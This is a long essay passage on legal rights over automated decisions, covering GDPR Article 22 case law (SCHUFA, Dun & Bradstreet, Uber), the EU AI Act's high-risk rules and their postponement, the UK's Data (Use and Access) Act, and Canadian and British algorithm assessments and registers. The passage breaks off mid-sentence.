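Some lawyers want individuals to have a right to have a person decide their case. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) observes that European law has embraced such a right and American law is moving towards it, though no jurisdiction has defined it precisely. Huq considers whether the right could be justified by accuracy, by people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, by the quality of the state's reasoning, or by harm to others. As The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* explains, Huq finds each justification inadequate and proposes a right to a better decision, whether a human or a machine makes it.

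Accuracy is the hardest problem for defenders of the right. Suppose a share *p* of a system's flags are correct. A reviewer overturns a share *h* of the wrong flags and, by mistake, a share *k* of the correct ones. She reduces the total number of errors only if:

*h*(1 − *p*) > *kp*

As a system improves, its reviewer has to become more discerning to avoid adding more errors than she removes. Suppose a reviewer overturns 60% of wrong flags and 5% of correct ones. The benefits agency's first system made 5,000 flags, 4,000 of them wrong. She would reduce the errors to 1,650, counting the 1,600 wrong flags she missed and the 50 correct ones she overturned. The much better system made 2,000 flags, only 100 of them wrong. She would correct 60 of those errors but introduce 95, raising the total from 100 to 135.

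That calculation counts all errors equally, but some do more harm than others. The 60 people whose wrongful suspensions she prevents would have lost income they were entitled to, while the 95 she wrongly clears keep an overpayment that the agency might still recover later. If a wrongful suspension is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a missed overpayment, the agency should keep her even though she makes more mistakes than she corrects. This argument still depends on results, however, and would favour the machine if her judgement were a little worse.

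Human judgement can also be defended on grounds other than accuracy. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that the flaws of human decisions do not show that automated ones are better, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Green cites a similar argument by Reuben Binns that justice to the individual requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context. One such decision is whether a parent neglected a child or was simply poor, which a more accurate forecast of what will happen to the child does not settle. But whether a claimant earned $1,000 in a given fortnight does not depend on ethics or context, and she has more reason to care whether the figure is correct than who calculates it.

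People may also feel that they deserve a person's attention. That feeling deserves respect, but a right to a human decision does not guarantee that attention. Unemployed people in Poland all met with a person for about five minutes, and some left without knowing that the software had sorted them. Public attitudes could also change. The Regulatory Review suggests that people may eventually call for AI to make government decisions.

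A right to human review is most useful after a decision, when a claimant has evidence that the model lacked, such as a payslip, and needs someone who will look at it and can change the outcome. This supports a right to a human hearing on appeal, even where the model is more accurate on average, because its average accuracy was measured without the payslip. It gives much less support to requiring a person to approve every initial decision.

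*The Right to a Human Decision* (Adam-Prassl, 2026) concludes that the European right to a human decision has failed on all counts, from ensuring accuracy to protecting dignity. It prefers that the law promote human agency by other means, since keeping a person in the process is no longer enough. For a claimant, agency would presumably include being able to see the software's result, add evidence and get an answer, and a reviewer's signature provides none of these.

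## Automated decisions under the GDPR

The European right to a human decision comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, which has applied to companies and public bodies since May 2018. A French law of 1978 had already restricted decisions based only on automated profiles, and the EU's 1995 data protection directive extended a similar rule to every member state, though people seldom relied on it.

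Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It then lists three exceptions and some safeguards. The article applies only if there was a decision, software made it alone, and its effects were significant enough, so disputes are often about whether these conditions were met.

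### Decision, "solely" and significant effect

An agency's decision to stop someone's benefit has a legal effect because it changes her legal position. The GDPR's recitals, the numbered explanations at the start of the law, give two further examples of what Article 22 covers: the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human involvement.

The word "solely" in Article 22 is harder to apply. In guidelines revised in 2018, Europe's data protection authorities wrote that an organisation cannot avoid the article by having an employee routinely apply the computer's output. The employee must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. The hurried involvement of Poland's job counsellors might not have met this test.

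In 2020 Ofqual maintained that its A-level grades were not automated decisions, because teachers supplied the rankings and exam board staff took part. But the rankings were only an input to the formula, and nobody looked again at an exceptional student's work after the formula had produced her grade. If human input were enough, hardly any system would be fully automated, since somebody usually enters the data. The authorities' test, which depends on who can change the result, seems much better.

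It is unclear whether being flagged by a fraud score is significant enough for Article 22 to apply. The Dutch court that struck down SyRI thought a risk report significantly affected the private life of the person it described, even though it had no legal effect. But the court did not need to decide whether Article 22 applied.

### The three exceptions

An organisation may automate a decision that is necessary for making or carrying out a contract with the person. In their guidelines, the authorities interpret "necessary" strictly, so the exception does not apply if a less intrusive method would work just as well. They accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to draw up a shortlist.

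A national or EU law can also authorise automated decisions if it lays down suitable safeguards. Benefits agencies usually need this exception because they have no contract with claimants. German law lets an authority issue a fully automated decision where legislation permits it and leaves the official no discretion or room for judgement. Dutch law has a general authorisation for public tasks, but it excludes decisions based on profiling (the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics). This authorisation could cover The Hague's wage deductions, which follow fixed rules. An agency would need a more specific law to stop benefits on the basis of a machine-learned fraud score.

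The last exception is explicit consent. Consent must be freely given, which according to the recitals is unlikely when there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly where a public authority is involved. European law therefore already reflects much of Stone and Mittelstadt's case against relying on consent.

Decisions based on especially sensitive data, such as health, religion or ethnic origin, must meet stricter conditions. They require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. The GDPR does not list nationality as sensitive data, although its use in the Dutch tax office's risk model caused serious harm.

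### Safeguards and the right of access

An organisation that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. These rights do not automatically apply where a law authorises the decision. That law must then provide safeguards, but the GDPR does not specify which ones. A claimant dealing with a state agency may therefore be better or worse protected than a bank customer, depending on the country.

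The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request, and can take up to two more if the case is complex. It need not suspend the decision in the meantime. The GDPR does not specify what evidence the reviewer must consider. If the reviewer looked only at the same data and score, the right to express a point of view would be of little use, but a person might have to go to court to establish that.

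A person who wants to contest a decision also needs to know how the organisation reached it. Article 15(1)(h) lets them ask whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them and, if so, obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and envisaged consequences for them. The GDPR guarantees this information only for decisions that Article 22 covers. If an official consults a score but genuinely makes the decision, the person may have no right under this provision to learn how the score works.

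### The dispute over a right to explanation

Lawyers argued for years over whether these provisions amounted to a legal right to explanation. In *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR required only an explanation of how a system works in general, not of why it reached a particular decision.

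The case against a right to explanation rests on the GDPR's text and history. Article 22 lists the rights to obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision, but not a right to an explanation. Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation of the decision, but recitals are not legally binding. The European Parliament wanted to put that right in the article itself, but the final text left it out. Article 15 uses the same words as the duty to inform people when an organisation collects their data. At that stage there is no decision yet, so the words could hardly require an explanation of one.

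Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* (2017) that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person who receives it. At the least, it should help that person use their other rights, including the right to contest a decision. Selbst and Powles also doubted that explaining a system was separate from explaining its individual decisions, because most systems always produce the same output from the same data. Someone who understood the system and knew their own data could therefore work out the reasons for a decision about them.

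Selbst and Powles better explained the purpose of the information, but Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that the wording allowed organisations to disclose very little. In 2014, under the older directive, Germany's Federal Court of Justice had allowed the credit agency SCHUFA to keep its scoring formula secret. The EU Court of Justice's first major ruling on Article 22 also concerned SCHUFA.

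### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

SCHUFA sells banks scores that estimate how likely a person is to repay. An applicant who was refused a loan asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA supplied the score and a rough outline of its method, but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information to lenders and made no decisions itself. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and the applicant took the authority to court in Wiesbaden.

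If SCHUFA was right that only the lender had made a decision, the applicant could not have obtained an explanation of the score from either company. The lender did not know how the score was calculated, and SCHUFA would not have had to explain it because it had made no decision.

In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the Court of Justice held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another organisation "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract with the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the score had a significant effect even though the banks, not the credit agency SCHUFA, refused the loans. The Court of Justice also treated Article 22 as a prohibition, so organisations must comply with it whether or not anyone objects.

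The ruling did not specify how strongly a decision must draw on a score. A high rate of agreement between scores and decisions does not prove that the decisions depend on the scores. Suppose a bank refuses 95 of 100 applicants with low scores, but 90 of the 100 also earn too little to repay. The bank might have refused most of them without the score. A better test would compare decisions about applicants with similar files but different scores, which requires data that banks have and applicants do not.

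The Court also left it to the Wiesbaden judges to decide whether a German provision on credit scoring was a valid authorisation under Article 22. It did not consider public agencies, though its reasoning seems to extend to them. Later that month, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the ruling to a score that the public employment service had designed to estimate jobseekers' prospects. It sent the case back for findings on how far counsellors' decisions would depend on the score. In Rotterdam, the ranking clearly determined whom the city investigated. The remaining question for a system like that would be whether the investigation affects someone as seriously as the refusal of a loan, and it is hard to see why such an intrusive one would not.

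### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the person must learn

In the Court's next major case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated the customer's credit standing as insufficient, according to the CJEU's own summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had neither given the customer meaningful information about the logic involved nor adequately explained why it could not. The court responsible for enforcing that ruling was unsure what the company had to do, so it asked the Court of Justice.

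In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court answered that the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It could be appropriate to state how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell had proposed. The explanation has to be intelligible and help the person challenge the decision, so just handing over an algorithm is not enough.

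This largely settled the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles, since the CJEU describes the right as one to an explanation of how the decision was taken "in respect of him or her". The right also requires more than a single counterfactual. If an agency using the points list had stopped a claimant's benefit automatically, a letter that mentioned only her self-employment would no longer be enough. She could insist on being told that her change of address had counted too, though the agency would still not have to justify counting it.

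The ruling's requirements for complex models are less clear. A list of important inputs from a method such as SHAP can mislead people about such models, and the words "actually applied" suggest that a plausible explanation is not enough. If so, an organisation that cannot accurately describe how its model uses a person's data should not rely on the model alone to make decisions. The Court did not say this, however, and a national court might accept an approximate explanation.

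A trade secret no longer automatically justifies refusing a customer's request, and national law cannot make it do so. A company that wants to withhold information must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. This is a sensible compromise because somebody outside the company sees the evidence. But the Court left the outcome to be decided case by case. The customer may also find it hard to argue that she needs information she has not seen, so the result depends a good deal on whether the authority has staff who can understand a scoring model.

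Neither ruling helps people when an official actually makes the decision and relies only modestly on a score. The separate right to explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act does not require the decision to be fully automated.

### Uber's blocked drivers

Article 22 also affects companies other than credit agencies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 against Uber, whose European headquarters are in the Netherlands. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. If the ratings stayed low, it blocked the account permanently. Drivers could not earn money through Uber while their accounts were blocked.

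The authority concluded that these were fully automated decisions, which Article 22 prohibited, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the French authority through a human rights organisation, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. Complaints from the same group of drivers had already led to fines of €10 million and €290 million in 2024 for other breaches of the GDPR. Uber has stopped the practices that the authority condemned but has appealed, and no court has yet given a final ruling.

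An earlier dispute shows how uncertain the result may be. Several other drivers sued Uber in Amsterdam after it deactivated their accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its employees had examined the cases before deactivating anyone. In 2021 the district court accepted this and found no automated decision. In 2023 the court of appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that the employees' part was more than symbolic. The courts reached different results on the same deactivations under the same article because the court of appeal demanded more proof of human involvement. Its approach is preferable because only Uber could know what its employees had done.

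The fine comes to about €4.8 million for each of the 171 drivers who complained, but none of it goes to them, and a driver who wants compensation for lost income must claim it separately. The fine also came at least four years after the conduct. It may well discourage other companies from blocking people by software alone, but drivers with rent to pay needed a person to review their case the week they were blocked.

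### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would have replaced people's right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that organisations may make such decisions only on one of the three existing grounds. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, criticised the move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions.

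Rewording the ban with three exceptions as a permission with three conditions would leave the same decisions allowed, though it could influence doubtful cases because courts tend to interpret exceptions narrowly. The proposed change on contracts would have a greater practical effect. The Commission wanted an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A bank could then let software decide every loan application, even if it had enough loan officers to assess them all. It would have to choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated systems, but it would not have to compare them with its loan officers. Customers would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

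Governments in the Council of the EU, which must agree the law with the European Parliament, resisted. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a Council text that appeared to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22. A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, also restores the right not to be subject to automated decisions. But its recital on Article 22 keeps the Commission's looser test for contracts, which is the change companies would notice most. Under that test, the fact that a human could also take the decision "does not prevent the controller" (the organisation responsible for the data) from automating it.

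The Council was due to agree its position at the end of June, but AAVIT, an industry association, reports in *Digital Omnibus* that a group of governments led by Germany asked for more time. The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 21 October. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. By then, the public argument had moved to cookies and the use of personal data to train AI. White's summary of the mandate, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, does not mention Article 22. The May text is therefore a guide to the Council's thinking on automated decisions, but not necessarily to the mandate's wording.

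Parliament has not settled its position. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two committees in June largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft. But Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree about the reform as a whole. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, quotes the social democrat Marina Kaljurand as refusing any compromise on data protection, while the conservative Aura Salla wants a real agenda of deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work through. Parliament should have a position in February 2027 and cannot begin negotiating with the Council until then. As of December 2026, Article 22 still has its original wording.

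Whatever they agree about contracts will make little difference to someone claiming a benefit, whose protection will still depend mainly on the national law that authorises the agency to automate its decisions.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since moved further from Article 22 than the Commission proposed to. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, removes the general prohibition on significant decisions made by software alone. An organisation can now base these decisions on almost any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, including its own legitimate interests. It no longer has to show that the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a specific law or based on explicit consent. Similar restrictions still apply to sensitive data such as health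 records, which are common in disability benefit claims.

In return, the organisation must tell people about such decisions, let them make representations, provide human intervention on request and let them contest the result. These duties apply to public authorities as well as companies. British law is clearer here than the GDPR, which leaves the safeguards to national legislation when a law authorises the decision. But people who do not know how to object, or have no time to, lose the protection that a prohibition would have given them automatically.

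The act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful involvement and which effects are significant. This could bring needed clarity, but it also lets a government that uses scoring systems help define when its own decisions need safeguards.

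A lawful decision must also meet conditions outside data protection law. A British benefits agency that wanted to stop payments based on a score alone would still need a statutory power to do so. The act may not apply at all to systems that only select cases. When DWP's advances model refers a request to an official who decides it without seeing the score, the official's involvement is probably meaningful. The applicant could cite SCHUFA to argue that the referral was itself a decision, but British courts may take account of new EU rulings without having to follow them. The applicant would also have to show that the referral was significant, which is difficult when the median delay for people whom the official then approves is one day.

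## Scoring systems under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts more weight on what software is for than on whether it made a decision alone, which matters a great deal under the GDPR. The Act regulates AI systems much as other EU laws regulate lifts and toys, so most duties fall on the provider, who develops a system or has it developed. The deployer, the body that uses the system under its own authority, has fewer duties. The people the system scores get only a few rights.

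### Which formulas count as AI

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system with some degree of autonomy that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions or decisions. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) point out that some automated decision-making systems do not meet this definition. The Act's recitals exclude software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's income averaging was such a rule, so an agency in the EU could use the same method without any duties under the Act. The Hague's wage deductions and the Dutch fraud scorecard would probably fall outside the Act too.

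However, hand-written rules do not always put a system outside the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, added a list of AI technologies that includes expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from rules supplied by specialists. A formula like Ofqual's would be hard to classify, because people wrote it but it used predictions estimated from past results. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition of an AI system also exclude some uses of logistic regression. Courts may well read that exclusion narrowly, since many lenders use logistic regression for credit scoring and it would be odd for the Act to list credit scoring as high-risk but not cover this method.

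A definition based on technique makes sense if the main worry is opacity, but Robodebt showed that a simple formula can also do great harm. An agency that wants to avoid the Act can choose a cruder formula. That is an improvement if the formula is readable and well tested, but not if it resembles the scorecard.

### The ban on social scoring

Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025, including scoring people over a period of time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The ban on scoring applies only if the score leads to harmful treatment that is unjustified, is out of proportion to the behaviour, or occurs in a context unrelated to the one the data came from. It covers companies as well as governments.

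The ban on social scoring does not stop a lender from using repayment records to decide on a loan. But it covers more than state ratings of citizens' general trustworthiness. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices give the example of a fraud score for household allowances that relies on facts with no apparent connection to fraud, such as a spouse's nationality or behaviour on social media. The Dutch tax office's model for childcare allowances, which used the applicant's own nationality, closely resembled this example. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, though each country decides how far it will fine its own public authorities.

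### The high-risk list

Annex III lists the uses of AI that count as high-risk, which are lawful but carry extra duties. The list covers systems that public authorities use to judge who qualifies for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. It also covers credit scores for individuals, and software used to decide who gets into a school or university or to evaluate what students have learned. In employment, it covers recruitment, promotion, dismissal and the monitoring of performance.

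Systems that detect financial fraud are exempt from the entry on credit scoring, but McCann FitzGerald's *Essential Services Spotlight* shows that the entry on benefits has no such exception. The European Commission's draft examples include a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud, for a case handler to assess. The Commission considers it high-risk because the flag determines who faces further scrutiny, delay or suspension. This approach treats selection more realistically than the GDPR, which focuses on the final decision.

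Annex III's list of high-risk uses oddly omits software that chooses which tax returns to inspect. The same technique can therefore be high-risk when an agency uses it on benefit claimants but free of these duties when a tax office uses it on taxpayers. The Commission reviewed Annex III in May 2026 and saw no immediate need to change it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

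### The exemption and profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system on the list if it does not materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as spotting incomplete forms so that staff can return them.
- It improves the result of work a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and does not replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
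- It prepares for an assessment, for instance by finding the relevant legal provisions for an official.

The European Commission wants providers to interpret these conditions narrowly. Scoring or ranking applications is not a narrow procedural task, and recommending an outcome in a particular case is more than preparation. A provider also cannot avoid the high-risk category just by requiring a person to take part or by splitting one system into several modules that look harmless.

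The exemption never applies to systems that profile people, and the Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling. Almost every scoring system profiles people, so the exemption matters mainly for office software used alongside scoring systems, such as translation tools.

The provider decides whether its system is exempt, though it must document its reasoning and enter the system in a public EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it and removed the entry's summary of why the provider thinks its system is not high-risk. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, while a journalist who suspects that a provider has wrongly exempted a score can see which condition the provider relies on but not its reasoning.

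The Commission's classification guidelines are not binding even in their final form, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Who owes what

Six articles matter most for accountability.

| Article | Who has the duty | What they must do | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions covering the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to interpret its output | Deployer |
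| 14 | Provider | Design the system so that a person can understand, override and stop it | Deployer's staff |
| 26 | Deployer | Appoint competent overseers, keep logs, and tell people that the system helps to make decisions about them | Staff and people affected |
| 27 | Public bodies, private providers of public services, and users of credit or life and health insurance scores | Assess the risks to people's fundamental rights before first use | Supervisory authority |
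| 49 | Provider, and any deployer that is a public authority | Register the system or its use | Mostly the public |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain the system's role and the main elements of a decision | A person affected who asks |

Most of this information goes to organisations. Article 13 gives a claimant no right to see the accuracy figures that an agency receives from its supplier. Under Article 26 she learns that a high-risk system is in use, but not what result it produced for her. That notice is still valuable because people cannot object to a score they do not know about. Employers must also tell workers and their representatives before using such a system at work, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

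The Act's requirements for human oversight go beyond having a person take part. A system's design must help overseers stay aware of automation bias, and Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* quotes the requirement that overseers have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Poland's job counsellors, who had about five minutes for each interview, could reasonably have argued that they lacked support. But the Act does not include Green's proposed requirement that an agency show its reviewers actually catch mistakes.

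Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months may be too short for someone who wants to contest a decision. Michigan finished reviewing the fraud findings from its MiDAS system in August 2017, almost four years after the system began issuing them.

Private companies have fewer duties to the public than agencies do. A private employer that buys a recruitment scoring system does not have to assess its effect on fundamental rights or register its use, but a bank must assess the effect of its credit scoring system on those rights. An organisation that has already carried out a data protection assessment can reuse the relevant parts in its fundamental rights assessment.

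A deployer that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but the Act sets no maximum fine for failing to assess a system's effect on rights or failing to explain a decision. It leaves those penalties to national law.

### Article 86 beside the GDPR

*Article 86* of the EU AI Act gives a person the right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision that a deployer took on the basis of a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on her that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the decision, which fills an important gap in the GDPR.

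The explanation must cover the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision. It is unclear how much detail this requires. Take the claimant who scored 75 points for a late report, a change of address and self-employment. The agency might tell her that the system recommended an investigation and an official agreed. That would describe the system's role, but it would not help her object to the points for her change of address. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If courts accept this, the agency would have to name all three items.

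An agency that gives a full explanation still does not have to reconsider its decision, because Article 86 lacks the GDPR's rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. A person can complain to the authority that supervises the system, and the authority can make the organisation correct or withdraw the system. She must use another law to get the decision about her reversed.

Article 86 also applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the GDPR will usually still govern fully automated decisions. Under the EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from November 2026, borrowers whose assessment involved automated processing can also ask for an explanation, human intervention and a review of the decision. Benefit claimants have no equivalent in EU law. National law can also restrict the right under Article 86 if the restriction complies with EU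 law. A government might try this for fraud scores by arguing that explanations would help people cheat.

When a credit agency such as SCHUFA runs the model and a bank buys the score, the Commission's draft examples treat the agency as the deployer. But Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer", and the bank takes the decision. The borrower may therefore have no right under Article 86 against either company, unless a court treats the score itself as a decision, as one did under the GDPR.

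### The postponement

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The amending regulation, which came into force a week earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. A system already in use when the duties begin remains outside the Act until its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

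Its recitals attribute the delay to late technical standards, which would show providers how to comply, and to late appointments of the national authorities that would supervise them. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, reports that only a limited number of countries, including Ireland and Italy, had notified the Commission of their official contact points, although the deadline for appointing authorities had passed in August 2025. Without standards or anyone to consult, providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and countries might have enforced different interpretations.

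In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the delay and suggested keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency. This seems right, because an agency does not need a technical standard to tell a claimant that software has scored her. It might need information from the provider to assess a system's risks, so there is a better case for postponing the Article 27 assessment than for postponing the notice. Governments also contributed to the delay by appointing authorities late, and they benefit from it because they use scoring systems themselves.

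The delay also widens the exemption for existing systems, because organisations have 16 more months to introduce them. A private lender that introduces a system by December 2027 may never have to comply if it does not significantly change the design, and a supplier can keep selling copies of the same model. It is unclear whether retraining a model on new data would count as a significant change, which may matter a great deal because many scores need regular retraining.

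### The right to explanation before December 2027

The amending regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to Chapter IX. According to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, obligations that the amendments do not address keep their original dates, so people have formally had this right since 2 August 2026.

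It is doubtful that anyone can use Article 86 yet. It applies to a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and Article 6, which makes systems on that list high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. However, the annex arguably identifies the systems well enough without Article 6.

Article 111(2) is a more serious obstacle. Under the consolidated text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, "this Regulation", and not just Chapter III, applies to operators of high-risk systems that went into service before the new starting date of 2 December 2027 only if those systems change significantly from that date onwards. Every system in use in December 2026 went into service before the starting date and cannot yet have changed after it, so, read literally, Article 86 binds nobody until then.

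A court might decide that a rule meant to spare companies from redesigning their systems should not block a right that requires no redesign. The argument is reasonable, but a claimant should not rely on it. For now, she is better off using the GDPR if software alone made the decision, and the national duty to give reasons if an official made it. The registration duty in Article 49 is also outside the postponed sections but depends on the same classification and transitional rule.

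### A welfare fraud model in 2028

Suppose Rotterdam introduces a model in January 2028 much like the one it used until 2021, which ranked welfare recipients for investigation using 500 learned decision trees.

The model learns its rules from data, so it is an AI system under the Act. The city must also consider the ban on social scoring. Its caseworkers collected most of the data while administering benefits, so the model uses that data in a related context, but a remark about somebody's appearance is a poor reason for an intrusive investigation. A cautious lawyer would have the developers remove such inputs. The model is high-risk because it helps the city decide whose benefits to reduce or reclaim, and because it profiles people, it cannot be exempt.

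If the city puts the model into service under its own name, it is both provider and deployer. The instructions that Article 13 requires then pass between municipal departments, so no outside customer can complain if they are inadequate. As provider, the city must check its training data for errors and bias, which should reveal that the "fraud" label includes honest mistakes. It must also document the model's accuracy and declare that the model meets the Act's requirements. For a benefits system, no independent body has to confirm that declaration. The old model was only 50% more effective than random selection. The Act sets no minimum accuracy, so the city could declare a similar result appropriate, but it would have to record the figure in a file that the supervisory authority can demand.

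As deployer, the city must assess the risks to recipients' rights, send the results to the authority and register its use of the model. It must train its investigators and give them the power to disregard a score. It must also tell all 30,000 recipients that the model scores them.

Suppose investigators visit a recipient, find an undeclared payment in her bank statements and cut her benefit. If she asks for an explanation, the city can argue that it based the cut on the statements, not the score. Her request would be stronger if she asked about the decision to investigate her, because the ranking largely determined that decision and a search of her home plainly affects her private life. If a court agrees, the city must explain clearly how the model's 500 decision trees led to the visit, and it may be difficult to do so accurately. To recover her benefit, she would still have to appeal under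 Dutch law and dispute the payment.

If Rotterdam introduced the same model in November 2027, the ban on social scoring would apply, but the city could wait until August 2030 to meet the Act's other requirements as long as it did not significantly change the model's design. At the old rate of about 1,000 investigations a year, the city would investigate roughly 2,700 people between the start of the high-risk duties and that deadline.

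## Impact assessments, registers and audits

Public bodies can also check scoring systems independently of the AI Act. An agency can assess a system's likely effects before using it, list it in a public register, or let auditors examine it. The resulting documents create accountability in Bovens's sense only if someone can question the agency about them and the agency may face consequences.

### Canada's visa triage

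Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to complete impact assessments for automated decision systems. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the assessment of software that sorts visitor visa applications made from abroad. The immigration department answered 65 questions about risks and 41 about safeguards. The resulting score put the system at level two of four, the level for moderate and reversible effects. Requirements at that level include bias testing, peer review and a means of recourse. A department's own answers therefore determine how closely anyone else examines its system.

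The software uses a decision tree to sort applications by complexity, and finds some routine applicants eligible without an officer. Officers make every refusal, and they do not see the software's analysis. The National Research Council, a federal research body, reviewed the model and praised the tree's transparency, but suggested trying more complex methods. The department replied that it preferred a model it could explain. This was a real exchange between an actor and a forum, though it was mostly about modelling technique.

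Applicants learned much less, because only nine of the 65 risk questions asked for a long written answer and many of the supporting documents are not public. Das and colleagues compared the assessment with 3,227 posts from Reddit forums on Canadian immigration, about 5% of which concerned these visas. One post was about a traveller with C$1,500 who wanted a visa for a four-hour stopover. An officer had refused it for insufficient funds. "Is this not enough?" the poster asked. Other posters tried to work out whether their nationality or an American visa would make a difference. The department had considered the effects on men and women, but the assessment contained little about nationality.

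The posts cannot show that the software treated anyone unfairly, because officers write the refusals and a vague letter would be just as vague without the triage. The study's point about waiting is stronger. The department rated the system's effect on people's rights as "little to no impact", while posters described official processing times rising from about 210 days to more than 390. One poster wanted her parents with her when her baby was born. Software that speeds up routine applications does little for people with complicated cases, and the assessment did not treat their waiting as a harm.

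### Public registers

The British government introduced a standard for publishing records of its algorithms in 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024, though by guidance rather than statute. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, counted 125 records, all but nine of them published since the start of 2025.

DWP withholds details in 17 fields of its record for the Universal Credit advances model, including how much data the model uses and who DWP shares it with. If DWP refused a freedom of information request on the same grounds, the requester could complain and have the refusal reviewed. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that departments risk "marking their own homework" because the register has no such procedure.

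DWP's most senior official told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee in a letter that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then rejected. That is at most about £700 per rejected request. DWP credits its wider controls with preventing far more fraud, but it did not answer when Trendall's colleagues asked whether the model had saved more than it cost.

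A register still helps people decide what to ask. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check in the Dutch Algorithm Register is out of date, but it lists the assessments the city carried out and links to one of them.

### Proving that a secret rule was followed

Agencies often withhold a formula because they fear that people will game it. Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2016), in *Accountable Algorithms*, proposed a way for an agency to keep its rule secret and still prove that it followed it. They aim at procedural regularity, which the abstract, reproduced by The Living Library, defines as decisions "made under an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". In outline, the method works like this:

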